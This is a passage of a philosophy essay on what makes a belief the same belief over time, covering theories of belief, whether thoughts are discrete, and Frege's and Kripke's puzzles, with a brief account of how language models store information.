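# What makes a belief the same belief over time, and whether language models have beliefs

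## Attitudes, their contents and the question of sameness

A propositional attitude is a state or act such as taking something to be so, wanting it to be so, doubting it or fearing it. Believing that it is raining is one, and hoping that it will stop is another. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell made such attitudes a central topic of analytic philosophy around 1900, and philosophers have argued ever since about what they are. Part of the argument is about what makes an attitude someone has today the same as one they had last week, and what makes it theirs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have recently given philosophers a new kind of case to consider, because they produce text that reads as if it came from someone with beliefs.

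On Monday Anna reads a notice on the door of her local bakery and judges that the bakery is closed for the whole of March. She soon starts thinking about something else, and the bakery does not cross her mind on Tuesday or Wednesday. On Thursday she wants bread and heads to the supermarket instead of the bakery. If a neighbour asked why, she would say that the bakery is closed.

Anna's attitude involves four things: a subject (Anna), a kind of attitude (believing, as opposed to hoping or fearing), a content (that the bakery is closed all March) and a time at which she has it. The entry *Belief* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard form of an attitude report as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. Only the tense of the verb indicates the time. That is enough for most discussions, but a question about sameness over time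 requires stating the time explicitly.

The content is a proposition, which philosophers generally take to be whatever a sentence expresses and its translation into German or Italian expresses too. The kind of attitude fixes how the subject stands to that content. Many philosophers sort the kinds by direction of fit: a belief is supposed to match the world and is false if it does not, while a desire is satisfied only when the world comes to match it. A rival baker can want the very thing that Anna believes. (Anna's content has a date in it on purpose. Had she thought "closed today", she would have needed a different form of words on Thursday to keep hold of the same fact, and that complication can wait.)

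Anna's judgment at the bakery door was an event that took a moment and was then over. Her belief, which lasted from Monday to Thursday, was a state, which has a duration but does not take place. One can ask how often Anna made the judgment and how long she has had the belief, but the questions sound odd the other way round. An attitude that is active at a given moment, like the judgment, is called occurrent. A belief that someone has even when not thinking of it is called standing, or dispositional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the difference between "Corina runs a six-minute mile", which can be true while Corina is asleep, and "Corina is running a six-minute mile", which cannot.

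Some philosophers would use the word "belief" only for the standing state. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, prefers "judgment" for the active kind. Eric Schwitzgebel goes further and suggests, in the draft paper *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), that there is no such thing as occurrent, or active, belief. On this view, judgment and belief can diverge. A person may sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal and yet often react as if they were not.

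Thursday is harder to classify than Monday. The belief led Anna to turn left, but she may not have thought about the bakery at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* reports a common usage on which an attitude is "online" when it causally influences behaviour or other mental states, and adds that online attitudes are often but not always conscious. On this usage, Anna's belief could have been online on Thursday without being conscious. Her four days therefore contain one definite judgment, perhaps a second on Thursday, and a standing belief throughout. Philosophers dispute whether conscious thinking divides into separate, countable judgments.

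Suppose Anna's husband Ben reads the same notice and draws the same conclusion. Anna and Ben have made two judgments in one sense and the same judgment in another. Philosophers distinguish these senses with the words "token" and "type". A token is one particular state or event, such as Anna's judgment at ten past nine on Monday. A type is a kind that many tokens can share, such as judging that the bakery is closed all March. Two printed copies of the notice are likewise two tokens of one type.

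This vocabulary lets us separate three questions about Anna that are easy to confuse: how many attitudes she has, when a later attitude is the same as an earlier one, and whose attitudes they are.

Beliefs are hard to count. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. If each belief were a separate item in memory, nobody could store them all. The usual answer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the person believes explicitly that there are eight and believes the rest only implicitly, because they can be inferred so quickly. But quickness comes in degrees, so there is no exact total. Other philosophers suggest that the mind stores something more like a map. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from every river, and there is no obvious answer to how many beliefs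 have changed. Similarly, Anna may have one belief about March or thirty-one about its days.

Anna has one body and one memory, so we hardly need to ask whose belief it is. With a language model, there are several candidates for the believer, and we have nothing as obvious as a body to help us choose between them.

As for sameness, people use the phrase "the same belief" for at least three relations.

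When people say that two believers have the same belief, they often mean that the beliefs have the same content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that we believe, as Galileo did, that the earth moves, so we can be said to have the same belief, even though he would presumably have expressed it in Italian. Sharing a belief in this sense doesn't require anything to have passed from his mind to ours.

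People who speak of "the same belief" sometimes mean the same token state. *The Prince and the Phone Booth* (Crimmins and Perry, 1989) treats beliefs as "concrete particulars" made up of the thinker's own notions of things and ideas of properties, which are also concrete. In this sense, Galileo's belief was his alone and ended when he died, if not before.

And sometimes they mean that the later state continues the earlier one. Anna believes it on Thursday because she came to believe it on Monday and has not lost it since. Memory connects the two states. As Frise puts it in *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, past seeing does not by itself explain present knowing, and something has to connect them.

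Two variations on Anna's week show that these relations don't always hold together. In the first, she forgets the notice completely on Tuesday, and on Wednesday night Ben tells her that the bakery is closed all March. Her belief on Thursday has the same content as Monday's but does not continue Monday's state. In the second, she never forgets, but her brain keeps the information by forming a new trace every night and letting the old one decay. Thursday's trace is a different particular from Monday's but descends from it, much as an entry copied into a new address book descends from the entry in the old one. The content is the same and the later state continues the earlier one, but the token is new.

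We can predict that Anna will turn left on Thursday if we know only the content of her belief and that she wants bread. But to say whether she has good grounds for the belief, we have to know its history, since in the first variation she is relying on Ben's word and in the second on what she read for herself. It is easy to show that a belief is the same in one sense and then claim that it is the same in another.

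### Three theories of belief

How long a belief lasts also depends on what a belief is, and there are three main families of answer.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula of Jerry Fodor, who did most to develop the view. For any organism O and any attitude A towards a proposition P, there is a computational relation R and a mental representation that means P, such that O has the attitude if and only if O bears R to that representation. Believing and wanting are then different relations that Anna can bear to the same sort of inner sentence, and philosophers loosely describe a believed sentence as being in the "belief box". On this account, reading the notice stored a representation in Anna's memory, and three days later, on Thursday, she retrieved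 it and it helped to cause her left turn. The belief persists for as long as the representation remains stored and available for use, which tends to make persistence all or nothing. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, asks what it would mean for a representation to be "half-stored". If Anna fails to recall the notice when it matters, the representationalist can call this a lapse in performance and say that she still has the belief. The theory does not settle whether she keeps the same belief through the nightly copying. "Belief" can name the particular stored token, in which case Anna has several successive beliefs in a week, or it can name the state of having such a representation in store, in which case she has one throughout.

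Dispositionalists hold that a belief consists in what the believer is inclined to do, think and feel, regardless of the mechanism that produces those inclinations. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002) sets out the most developed version of this view. Each belief has a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with it. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the cluster includes saying so in the right circumstances, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, feeling surprise at finding none, and concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. A person has the belief if they match the stereotype closely enough, in the respects that matter to whoever is describing them. Some failures do not count against the match, as when a man denies having any beer because there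 is a gun to his head. Anna's belief therefore persists for as long as she goes on matching the stereotype. It does not depend on the survival of any inner item, so the nightly copying makes no difference provided her dispositions never lapse. The belief also need not end at a particular moment. Schwitzgebel describes forgetting the telephone number of an old apartment in Berkeley. At first he recalled it easily, later with effort, then only with a prompt, and in the end perhaps could not even pick it from a list. In the middle of that process it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it, and once someone has described all the dispositions there are "no further facts to report".

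Representationalists find dispositionalism shallow. In *Against dispositionalism*, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argue that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that a theory of belief should find the generalisations that govern how people acquire, store and change them. They object that a list of dispositions leaves out the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that nobody thinks an extravert must have an internal switch set to "E", although something inside surely explains the extraversion. A later paper, *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, adds that representationalism "overcommits on cognitive architecture". Persistence raises a difficulty for each view. Gradual forgetting is awkward for those who think of a belief as a stored item. The difference between keeping a belief and learning the same thing again is awkward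 for dispositionalists. Schwitzgebel is inclined to think that dispositions to future conduct, thought and feeling are enough to characterise a belief, but Anna's dispositions on Thursday may be much the same whether she kept the belief or relearned it, apart from what she would say about how she found out.

Interpretationists, of whom Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best known, explain belief by starting from an observer who attributes it. Davidson imagines someone who meets a speaker of an unfamiliar language and has to work out what the speaker means, believes and wants, all at once, from the speaker's behaviour in its surroundings. For Davidson, a believer is a being who could be successfully interpreted in this way. Dennett asks when it is useful to take what he calls the intentional stance, which means attributing beliefs and desires to a system and predicting that it will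 act rationally given them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and lays in provisions. A purely physical description would not show what these actions have in common, but they fit the pattern of someone who believes that a hurricane may be coming, and for Dennett there is nothing more to having the belief than fitting such a pattern. David Lewis posed a similar problem but, as Chalmers notes, let the interpreter use all the physical facts about the person, whereas Davidson allowed only behaviour.

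For an interpretationist, then, Anna has one belief from Monday to Thursday if the best interpretation of her whole week attributes it to her throughout. It probably does, because her conduct is simpler to explain if she formed the belief at the door and kept it than if she lost it and regained it. But she did nothing on Tuesday or Wednesday that bears on the bakery. Davidson and Dennett both accept that incompatible interpretations may sometimes be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. If two interpretations of Anna's Tuesday were equally good, there might be no fact about whether her belief had lasted. A representationalist would insist that there is such a fact, and that it depends on what is in her head.

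### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how training sets these weights. The network predicts what comes next in stretches of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error, over millions or billions of examples. Further training on sample conversations and human rankings of answers turns the model into a chatbot.

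The model works on tokens, in a sense of the word that has nothing to do with types: here a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next one,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

For instance, after "To be or not to", the model may give "be" the highest probability. The system adds a likely token to the text, feeds the longer text back in and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The model's context is all the text it has before it at a given point, including the user's messages and its own earlier replies. As the context passes through the network, each layer uses the text and the weights to compute temporary values called activations. Chalmers suggests that, roughly, a network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and standing attitudes in its weights.

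A language model's weights do not normally change during a conversation. Deployed models "remain largely static", according to Google Research's *The sleep framework* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2026), which proposes a way for them to go on learning. Other experimental exceptions include a model that edits its own weights, described in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). In a conventional system, whatever the user supplies goes into the prompt, and the model reads it again at every request (Hernández-Lobato, *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, 2026). Reading the notice left a trace in Anna's memory, whereas a conventional model that learns from a user's first message that the bakery is closed has the same weights afterwards. It can use the information in its tenth reply because the message is still in the context.

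## Whether thinking is a series of separate thoughts

Counting Anna's judgments, one on Monday and perhaps another on Thursday, assumes that each judgment is a separate event. The American psychologist and philosopher William James thought that conscious life does not come in separate pieces. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he rejected "chain" and "train" as descriptions of it and proposed "stream".

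James argued that our awareness is continuous even when the things we think about come one after another, with gaps and shocks between them. When we hear thunder, for example, we hear it as breaking a silence, so some awareness of the silence continues into our awareness of the thunder. The passage from one thought to the next is part of thinking, just as a joint in bamboo is part of the wood. Thinking does change speed, and James compared it to a bird that alternately flies and perches. He suggested that people overlook the faster parts because stopping to examine one ends it. He also argued that because no brain state dies away instantly, each mental state must shade into the next.

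If James is right, Anna can't strictly have the same thought twice. Every experience alters the brain a little, and he inferred that no mental state ever recurs exactly. We can still think about the same object twice. Anna's judgments on Monday and Thursday would concern the same closure and resemble each other, but the thoughts and feelings that accompany and influence them would differ.

The British philosopher Peter Geach answered James in "What Do We Think With?", an essay in *God and the Soul* (1969). Geach held that we can count thoughts as first, second, third and so on, that all the elements of a complex thought are present at once, and that no thought turns gradually into another. Elijah Chudnoff quotes the central passage in *Cognitive Phenomenology* on The Brains Blog.

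The argument goes back to Geach's earlier book *Mental Acts*, and Soteriou reconstructs it in *Content and the Stream of Consciousness*. We distinguish acts of judging by their content, which is what the person judges to be so. What makes two contents different is a further question. The content usually has several elements. A speaker says the words for these elements one at a time, but the elements of a judgment cannot occur one at a time. If something had distracted Anna when she had got only as far as "the bakery", she would have made no judgment at all, rather than half of one. Geach concluded that a thought has no parts that occur one after another.

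He then inferred that there is no gradual transition between thoughts either. Gaultier (2018), in *On the Processuality of Thought*, explains this step using a later book by Soteriou. In speech, one utterance of a word can belong to two clauses. In "there's a baker lives upstairs", "a baker" finishes the first clause and starts the second. Two judgments could overlap in this way only if the elements of a judgment followed one another in time. Since those elements don't, two judgments can share an element of content but not a stretch of time, and neither can unfold into the other.

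Geach was a little unfair to James. Both discuss the thought that the pack of cards is on the table, and Geach dismissed as a fantasy the idea that parts of this thought become prominent one after another, as the words do. But James said that any stretch of the thought, however short, is a thought of the whole object, and he explicitly denied that the thought has one part for the cards and another for the table. He added that the thought lasts as long as the sentence and that its emphasis shifts from the cards to the table. Geach's point about elements does not refute this, because a thought's elements could all be present at once while the thought lasts and changes in emphasis, just as the notes of a chord can sound together for four beats while the chord grows louder.

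Geach needed a separate argument to deny that thoughts last, and he took it from the way we talk. In a passage that Futility Closet (2021) reprints, he agrees that a mental image could stay in someone's mind for as long as a beetle takes to crawl across a table. But he thinks it would be nonsense to say that someone "was thinking" a given thought for the length of the crawl. He held that a series of thoughts can occur to a man during half an hour by the clock, but that no stretch of physical events is even roughly simultaneous with any one of them. This is different from concluding that thoughts are instantaneous.

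Geach wanted this result because he thought it showed that thinking is not a bodily activity, since we can time bodily activities with a clock. *A Correction to Dillard's Reading of Geach's Temporality Argument for Non-Materialism* (2023) points out, against Dillard, that the argument concerns occurrent thoughts, not standing beliefs. In *Out of the Ordinary*, Dillard (2024) questions the premises that thinking is a basic activity and that nobody can time it. One can accept that thoughts are countable without concluding that thinking is not bodily, because some physical changes, such as a party becoming lively, can't be timed to the exact second either.

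### Whether separate thoughts can belong to a stream

Chudnoff agrees with Geach that thoughts are discrete, and denies that this keeps them out of James's stream. His method is to define the stream precisely and see what would contradict the definition. A minimal stream of consciousness is a binary relation between times and experiences. It works like a list that pairs each moment with the experiences the person is having then. If S(t) stands for the experiences paired with moment t, a Jamesian stream is a minimal stream that also meets three conditions:

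- *Synchronic Unity.* The experiences in S(t) tend to be unified, as the sound of rain and the smell of coffee can be for someone at breakfast.
- *No Constancy.* If t₁ ≠ t₂, then S(t₁) ≠ S(t₂).
- *Diachronic Unity.* Around any moment t that is not isolated there is some interval such that the experiences in S(t) tend to be unified with those at the other moments in it.

Chudnoff then restates Geach's two observations, and adds two stronger claims that an opponent of the stream might want:

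- *Simultaneity.* If someone thinks that p at t, every part of that thought occurs at t.
- *Disjointness.* If someone thinks that p at one time and that q at another, the two thoughts share no parts.
- *Disunity.* Two such thoughts are never diachronically unified with each other.
- *Discontinuity.* A thought is never diachronically unified with any experience at another time.

Simultaneity applies only within a single thought, so it leaves open how that thought is related to what comes before and after. Disjointness applies across two times, but it rules out only shared parts, which unity over time does not seem to require. Seeing a lemon and tasting it a moment later can belong to one continuous experience without sharing any part. Perhaps they are unified because both are parts of some larger experience, and two thoughts could be unified in the same way.

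Even if Disunity were true, thoughts could still occur in a stream, though they could not form one on their own. Chudnoff compares thoughts to the whole numbers. There is no whole number between 3 and 4, but both also lie on the real number line, which continues between them without gaps. Similarly, Anna's judgments could be a discrete series within a continuous flow of sights, sounds and inner speech. Discontinuity would have to be true for each thought to interrupt the stream, and Chudnoff sees no clear reason to believe it.

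He makes a similar point about the brain in answer to a reader. A continuous brain process might produce a discrete series of mental states, one each time the process crosses some threshold. James therefore cannot infer from gradual changes in the brain that thoughts shade into one another.

Soteriou uses Geach to give a different reason for keeping judgments out of the stream. He starts from Brian O'Shaughnessy's claim that everything in the stream must be going on. Even an experience that stays the same is constantly renewing itself, whereas a person can continue to know that 9 and 5 make 14 without anything happening. Beliefs are therefore not in the stream. Soteriou then uses Zeno Vendler's classification of verbs to decide where judgments belong. Verbs can stand for states (believing), activities (walking), accomplishments, which take time and have an end point (building a house), or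 achievements, which are over as soon as they begin (noticing).

Judging is an achievement, an instantaneous change by which a person acquires a belief. If it were an accomplishment, Anna could be interrupted after she had begun to judge that the bakery was closed but before she had judged it. Soteriou asks what she could have done by then that would count as beginning. She might have read the notice or wondered whether the bakery was closed, but that came before the judgment and was not part of it. Judging is not an activity either. A person can imagine for a minute that there is a beetle in a box, but has to keep doing something to keep imagining it. Once Anna has judged that the bakery is closed, she has the belief and need do nothing more. A series of such changes, with beliefs persisting in between, contains nothing that unfolds over time, so it cannot by itself be a stream.

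This account fits Anna's case better on Monday, when she acquires the belief that the bakery is closed, than on Thursday. If she consciously judges on Thursday that it is closed, she doesn't acquire the belief, because she has already had it for three days. Some other state would have to change, and Soteriou does not identify one in his argument.

Besides judging, thinking includes calculating, supposing and imagining, which all take time. Soteriou replies on Geach's behalf that a calculation may still break down into states and the changes between them. Marta Jorba argues that the notion of "processive character" behind this kind of argument is flawed, and she rebuilds the argument based on whether an episode is part of a process. The rebuilt argument succeeds for judging and understanding but fails for entertaining a thought, that is, having it in mind without accepting or rejecting it.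 Jorba adds that even the episodes it excludes can be fundamentally related to episodes that do unfold. Her conclusion therefore suits defenders of cognitive phenomenology, the view that thinking has a conscious character of its own, beyond any images or inner words. Siewert's *On needing time to think* (2020) defends the same view by examining what it is like to produce and understand language, which he thinks undercuts the argument from timing.

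Much of this disagreement is about what counts as being in a stream. Chudnoff's definition requires only that experiences at nearby times be unified, while O'Shaughnessy requires each experience to be a process or an event that is not just a change of state. Someone could accept either view and describe Anna's judgments the same way. Geach, Soteriou and Chudnoff agree that judgments are discrete. James has no good argument against them, because his best observations are about consciousness in general. He said he used "thinking" for every form of consciousness.

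### Counting a short inference

If judgments are discrete, we can count them, but the total depends on what we count. Suppose Anna is planning a birthday party for Ben and makes an inference in three steps:

p: The bakery is closed all March.
q: The party is on 20 March.
r: So the bakery is closed on the day of the party.

She judges that p, then spends twenty seconds trying to remember the date of the party. The phone rings and she talks to her sister for five minutes. When she comes back to the problem, she judges again that p, remembers that q, and concludes that r, all within ten seconds.

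Anna had three thoughts if we count by content and four if we count by act, because she judged that p twice. If we count by duration, there were two stretches of thinking, which lasted thirty seconds in total. Gaultier's distinction explains why the last count is so different. Thinking about something is an activity, which a person can interrupt and resume, while the judgments a person makes while thinking have no duration. On Soteriou's view, Anna's judgments took up none of the thirty seconds. Geach would say that we cannot assign them clock times.

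Other totals are defensible. Gaultier describes drawing a consequence as judging that it follows. If Anna also judged that r follows from p and q, she had four contents and made five judgments. She had a single standing belief that p throughout the five and a half minutes, and did not lose it during the phone call and regain it afterwards, so counting her judgments would give the wrong number of beliefs.

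James would regard the figures as a convenience, like treating a curve as a series of short straight lines. Chudnoff thinks the figures can be exact, because a person either has a given attitude to a given content or does not, though he allows that it can be hard to find out what the attitudes are. When a reader raised a passage of unpunctuated interior monologue from Joyce's *Ulysses*, he answered that such a monologue might be continuous and still accompany a discrete series of attitudes, even if nobody could say exactly which attitudes they were.

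### Three kinds of order

Anna made her judgments that afternoon in the order p, p, q, r, but the order could easily have been different. She might have remembered the date first, or even begun with a hunch that the bakery would be closed on the day and only then worked out why.

The parts of a thought's content have an order that is independent of time. "Anna is older than Ben" and "Ben is older than Anna" contain the same elements but differ in who has which role. Rewording the first sentence as "Than Ben, Anna is older" puts Ben first without changing the roles. In *Thought and Time*, McGinn says that speakers assemble an utterance word by word, but that thinkers do not think one half of a conjunction, then "and", then the other half. Instead, a conjunctive thought is conjunctive from the start. McGinn grants that the brain may need time to form a thought, and denies only that it adds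 the concepts one after another.

The premises and conclusion of an inference are ordered by what supports what. In Anna's inference, p and q together support r, even if she thinks of r first. Neither premise comes before the other in this order, so it is only partial, whereas her four judgments came one after another. We need to know what supports what to tell whether her reasoning was good, and we also need to know the order in which she had her thoughts to tell how she reached the conclusion.

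### A succession of thoughts and a thought of succession

Suppose Anna judges on Monday that the bakery has closed, and on Tuesday that the supermarket has extended its hours. She can have these thoughts in that order without thinking about the order. To think that the bakery closed before the supermarket extended its hours, she needs a further thought about both events. James made the general point that things thought in relation "must be thought together".

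He is also the source of the slogan that Hoerl (2013) uses as a title, *‘A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself, is Not a Feeling of Succession’*. Hoerl, who is writing about perception, finds two claims in it. The modest one is that not every succession of experiences is an experience of succession. For example, we see a clock's second hand move, but we see the hour hand first in one place and later in another, and have to work out that it has moved. Philosophers disagree about the stronger claim, that an experience of succession never consists of a succession of experiences. Some hold that hearing the note *do* followed by *re* is an experience that takes time and has the hearing of each note as a part. Others hold that, when *re* sounds, the listener's experience presents *do* as just past.

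If Geach is right about Simultaneity, the stronger claim looks right for judgments. A judgment that one thing came before another has all its elements at once, so it cannot consist of a judgment about the first thing followed by a judgment about the second.

Inference also takes more than making judgments in sequence. Anna could have judged that p, judged that q, and then learned from Ben that r. Her judgments would have had the same contents in the same order, but she would have inferred nothing. (Similarly, we couldn't tell from a dated list of a machine's attitudes whether it had inferred anything.) To infer that r, she has to rely on p and q in concluding it. But by then her judgments that p and that q are over, and McGinn seems right that people do not have premises and conclusion in mind at the same time. She must therefore rely on something that outlasted the judgments, and the obvious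 candidate is her standing belief in each premise.

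## When two thoughts differ in content

Anna's three thoughts about the party clearly had different contents, because they were about different facts. It is harder to decide whether two thoughts differ in content when they ascribe the same property to the same thing.

Suppose Anna has read *Middlemarch* and knows from the cover that George Eliot wrote it. In a history of Victorian magazines, she has also read about Mary Ann Evans, who helped edit the *Westminster Review*. She doesn't know that "George Eliot" was Evans's pen name. She says yes if someone asks her whether George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, but no if they ask whether Mary Ann Evans did. Both questions are about the same woman, so her two answers can't both be right.

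This is an instance of Frege's puzzle. "George Eliot is George Eliot" is trivial, while "George Eliot is Mary Ann Evans" would be news to Anna, although each sentence identifies the same woman with herself. Frege's own example was Venus, which had two ancient names, Hesperus and Phosphorus. His solution, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, was that a name has both a bearer and a sense, or mode of presentation, which is a way of thinking of the bearer. Anna thinks of one woman in two ways, as a novelist and as an editor. If contents consist of senses, she has accepted one content and rejected another.

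### A test for difference

This solution requires some way of telling when senses differ. The British philosopher Gareth Evans (not to be confused with the novelist) found one in Frege's writings and named it the Intuitive Criterion of Difference. Two contents differ if a rational person who grasps both could, at one time, take an attitude to one and not to the other. João Branquinho (1992), in *Direct Reference, Cognitive Significance and Fregean Sense*, puts the criterion into symbols, which we can rearrange as

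◇∃A∃x∃t [G(x,p,t) ∧ G(x,q,t) ∧ A(x,p,t) ∧ ¬A(x,q,t)] → p ≠ q.

Here ◇ means "it is possible that" and ∃ means "there is". A is a kind of attitude, x is a rational person and t is a time. G(x,p,t) means that x grasps p at t, and A(x,p,t) means that x has attitude A to p at t. In Anna's case, x is Anna, t is the moment of the questions and A is belief. The content p is that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, and q is that Mary Ann Evans did.

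- G(x,p,t): Anna understands what it would be for George Eliot to have written the book.
- G(x,q,t): She understands what it would be for Mary Ann Evans to have written it.
- A(x,p,t): She believes that George Eliot wrote it.
- ¬A(x,q,t): She does not believe that Mary Ann Evans wrote it.

Anna is ignorant of a fact but perfectly rational, so the four conditions can hold together. Therefore p ≠ q.

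If Ben tells Anna about the pen name, she will believe both contents, but they will still differ, because a rational person could believe one without the other. Relying on what is possible in this way creates a problem when people think about what they can see. Soutif and Márquez Sosa (2022), in *Travis-Like Cases and Adequate Ideas*, discuss someone who looks at the bow and stern of a ship and assumes that they belong to one ship. She could have wondered whether there were two, and she could have divided up what she saw in countless other ways. If every possible doubt adds another mode of presentation, she has far more of them than she uses. Vojislav Bozickovic, whose book they are reviewing, therefore requires that the thinker actually be in a position to take conflicting attitudes, rather than that such attitudes be merely possible. Soutif and Márquez Sosa doubt that this removes all the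 extra modes of presentation, since what counts as thinking the same thing may vary with the occasion.

The criterion also can't show that two thoughts have the same content, only that they differ. Anyone who grasps both "1038 + 3456 = 4494" and "(1039 − 1) + 3456 = 4494" will presumably believe both or neither. Branquinho points out that we might still count them as two contents, because they differ in structure.

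### Coarser contents

Some philosophers deny that Anna's case meets the fourth condition. Millians, named after John Stuart Mill, hold that a name contributes only its bearer to a content. Combined with Russell's view of contents, this means that p and q both consist of the same woman and the property of having written *Middlemarch*. Anyone who believes p then believes q, so on this view Anna believes that Mary Ann Evans wrote the book, even though she denies it. The philosopher Nathan Salmon explains her denial by saying that she believes the content under one "guise" and fails to recognise it under another. Millians can still accept the criterion, which follows from the logic of identity, while denying that Anna meets its conditions.

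Branquinho therefore proposes a stronger version. Anna disbelieves q, which is more than failing to believe it. Branquinho calls belief and disbelief antagonistic attitudes, as are certainty and doubt. According to the stronger criterion, two contents differ if a rational person could have antagonistic attitudes to them at the same time. Millians have to reject this, because on their view Anna both believes and disbelieves a single content without being irrational. Logic alone does not establish the stronger criterion, which depends on the intuition that a rational person would not both believe and disbelieve the same content.

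On a still coarser view, held by Robert Stalnaker and others, a belief's content is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which the belief would be true. If a name stands for the same person in every world, p and q are again the same content. So are any two mathematical truths, because they hold in every world.

| Two beliefs | Contents made of modes of presentation | Contents made of objects and properties | Contents as sets of possible worlds |
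|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*; Mary Ann Evans wrote *Middlemarch* | Different | Same | Same |
| George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*; the author of *Silas Marner* wrote *Middlemarch* | Different | Different | Different |
| Seven is prime; there are infinitely many primes | Different | Different | Same |
| The bakery is closed; the bakery is closed and seven is prime | Different | Different | Same |

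The third row is the hardest to accept. Anna knows that seven is prime and has never wondered how many primes there are, yet on the possible-worlds view she already believes there are infinitely many.

Coarse contents have advantages too. Williamson, in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, notes that formal models of knowledge and probability ignore differences in mode of presentation, which makes the models mathematically simpler and more powerful. He also argues that modes of presentation don't fit the way we report beliefs. Suppose Ben says, "Anna believes that I am ill." If "I" contributed the special way in which each person thinks of themselves, Ben would be saying that Anna believes herself to be ill, but nobody can understand his sentence that way. A Fregean can give a more complicated account of "I" in reports, but Williamson's point is that the straightforward account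 should not even come close to predicting this reading.

### One name, two thoughts

Saul Kripke's "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979) presents cases that are a problem for every side in this dispute. Pierre, who lives in France and speaks only French, hears wonderful things about London and says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating, and says "London is not pretty". He never realises that "Londres" and "London" name the same city, and he still stands by what he said in French.

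Kripke generates the puzzle from only two principles. The first, disquotation, is that a normal speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection believes what the sentence means. The second is that a correct translation of a true sentence is true.

1. Pierre assents to "Londres est jolie", so by disquotation "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true in French.
2. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
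3. Pierre assents to "London is not pretty", so by disquotation he believes that London is not pretty.

Pierre therefore has contradictory beliefs. Even if he is a brilliant logician, he cannot find the mistake by logic alone, because he "lacks information, not logical acumen", as Kripke puts it. He was not careless either, since his evidence in each place was as good as that of the people around him.

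Kripke's other case involves no translation. Peter hears of Paderewski, a famous pianist, and concludes that Paderewski had musical talent. He later hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. Peter thinks that politicians are never musical, so he takes this to be a different man and concludes that "Paderewski had no musical talent". In fact they were the same man. By the stronger criterion, Peter's thoughts about him have two different contents. A Fregean could assign a different sense to each name in the George Eliot case, but Peter would express both contents with the same name in the same language, so his words don't determine which one he has in mind.

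Kripke used these cases to defend Millians against the standard objection that their view leads to absurd results when one name is swapped for another in belief reports. He showed that similar absurdities arise without any swapping. Laurier replies that the Paderewski case probably presupposes the Millian view of names.

Salmon accepts that Pierre has contradictory beliefs. In *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, he defends disquotation and blames its converse, the principle that a speaker who believes something and isn't reticent will be disposed to assent to the sentence that expresses it. Pierre will not assent to "London is pretty", so the converse implies that he does not believe London is pretty. We have just shown that he does, so we would contradict ourselves if we accepted the converse, and Salmon concludes that it is false. According to Salmon, Kripke leaned instead towards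 saying that it is neither true nor false that Pierre believes London is pretty.

Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, keeps Pierre consistent by denying that "London is pretty" gives the content of his belief. Lewis imagines a world in which planners beautified Bristol and renamed it after a Sir Ogdred Londer, so that the French called it "Londres", while London decayed into slums. Pierre would not be surprised to learn that he lived in that world. Everything he believes is true there, yet London is not pretty there, so his belief cannot have been that London is pretty in the sense we would give those words. Lewis can treat contents as sets of worlds and still give Pierre's two beliefs different contents. But this does not help with mathematics, because mathematical truths all hold in the same worlds.

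A Fregean can say that Pierre and Peter each have two modes of presentation, while a rival explanation appeals to how a person's thoughts are coordinated. Williamson objects to the Fregean explanation with a case about two synonyms, "furze" and "gorse". Penny learns "furze" from bushes in yellow flower and "gorse" from bare brown ones, and doesn't realise that they are the same shrub. Williamson concludes that "Penny believes that furze has yellow flowers" and "Penny believes that gorse has yellow flowers" are both true or both false, because the words in our reports have our meanings, not hers, and for us they mean the same. He thinks we therefore need to explain why people are tempted to accept the first report and reject the second.

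A Fregean could concede this about reports and keep modes of presentation for describing how an individual thinks. That seems better if the aim is to count Peter's thoughts or predict what he will do. Salmon also needs two guises to explain why Peter doesn't notice the contradiction. So both sides accept that Peter thinks of Paderewski in two ways, but they disagree about whether the difference is one of content. Branquinho denies that this is only a matter of notation, since Salmon and the Fregeans disagree about whether Anna believes that Mary Ann Evans wrote *Middlemarch*.

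### Extending the test over time

Gareth Evans meant the criterion to apply to one person at one time. Suppose we let the times differ:

◇∃A∃B∃x∃t₁∃t₂ [A(x,p,t₁) ∧ B(x,q,t₂) ∧ Ant(A,B)] → p ≠ q,

where Ant(A,B) means that A and B are antagonistic. On Monday Anna believes that the bakery is closed all March. On Friday Ben tells her that the notice was a year out of date, and she comes to disbelieve it. If we let both p and q be that content, the conditions hold and we get p ≠ p, which is absurd. Nobody could ever change their mind on this rule, because the new attitude would always have a new content.

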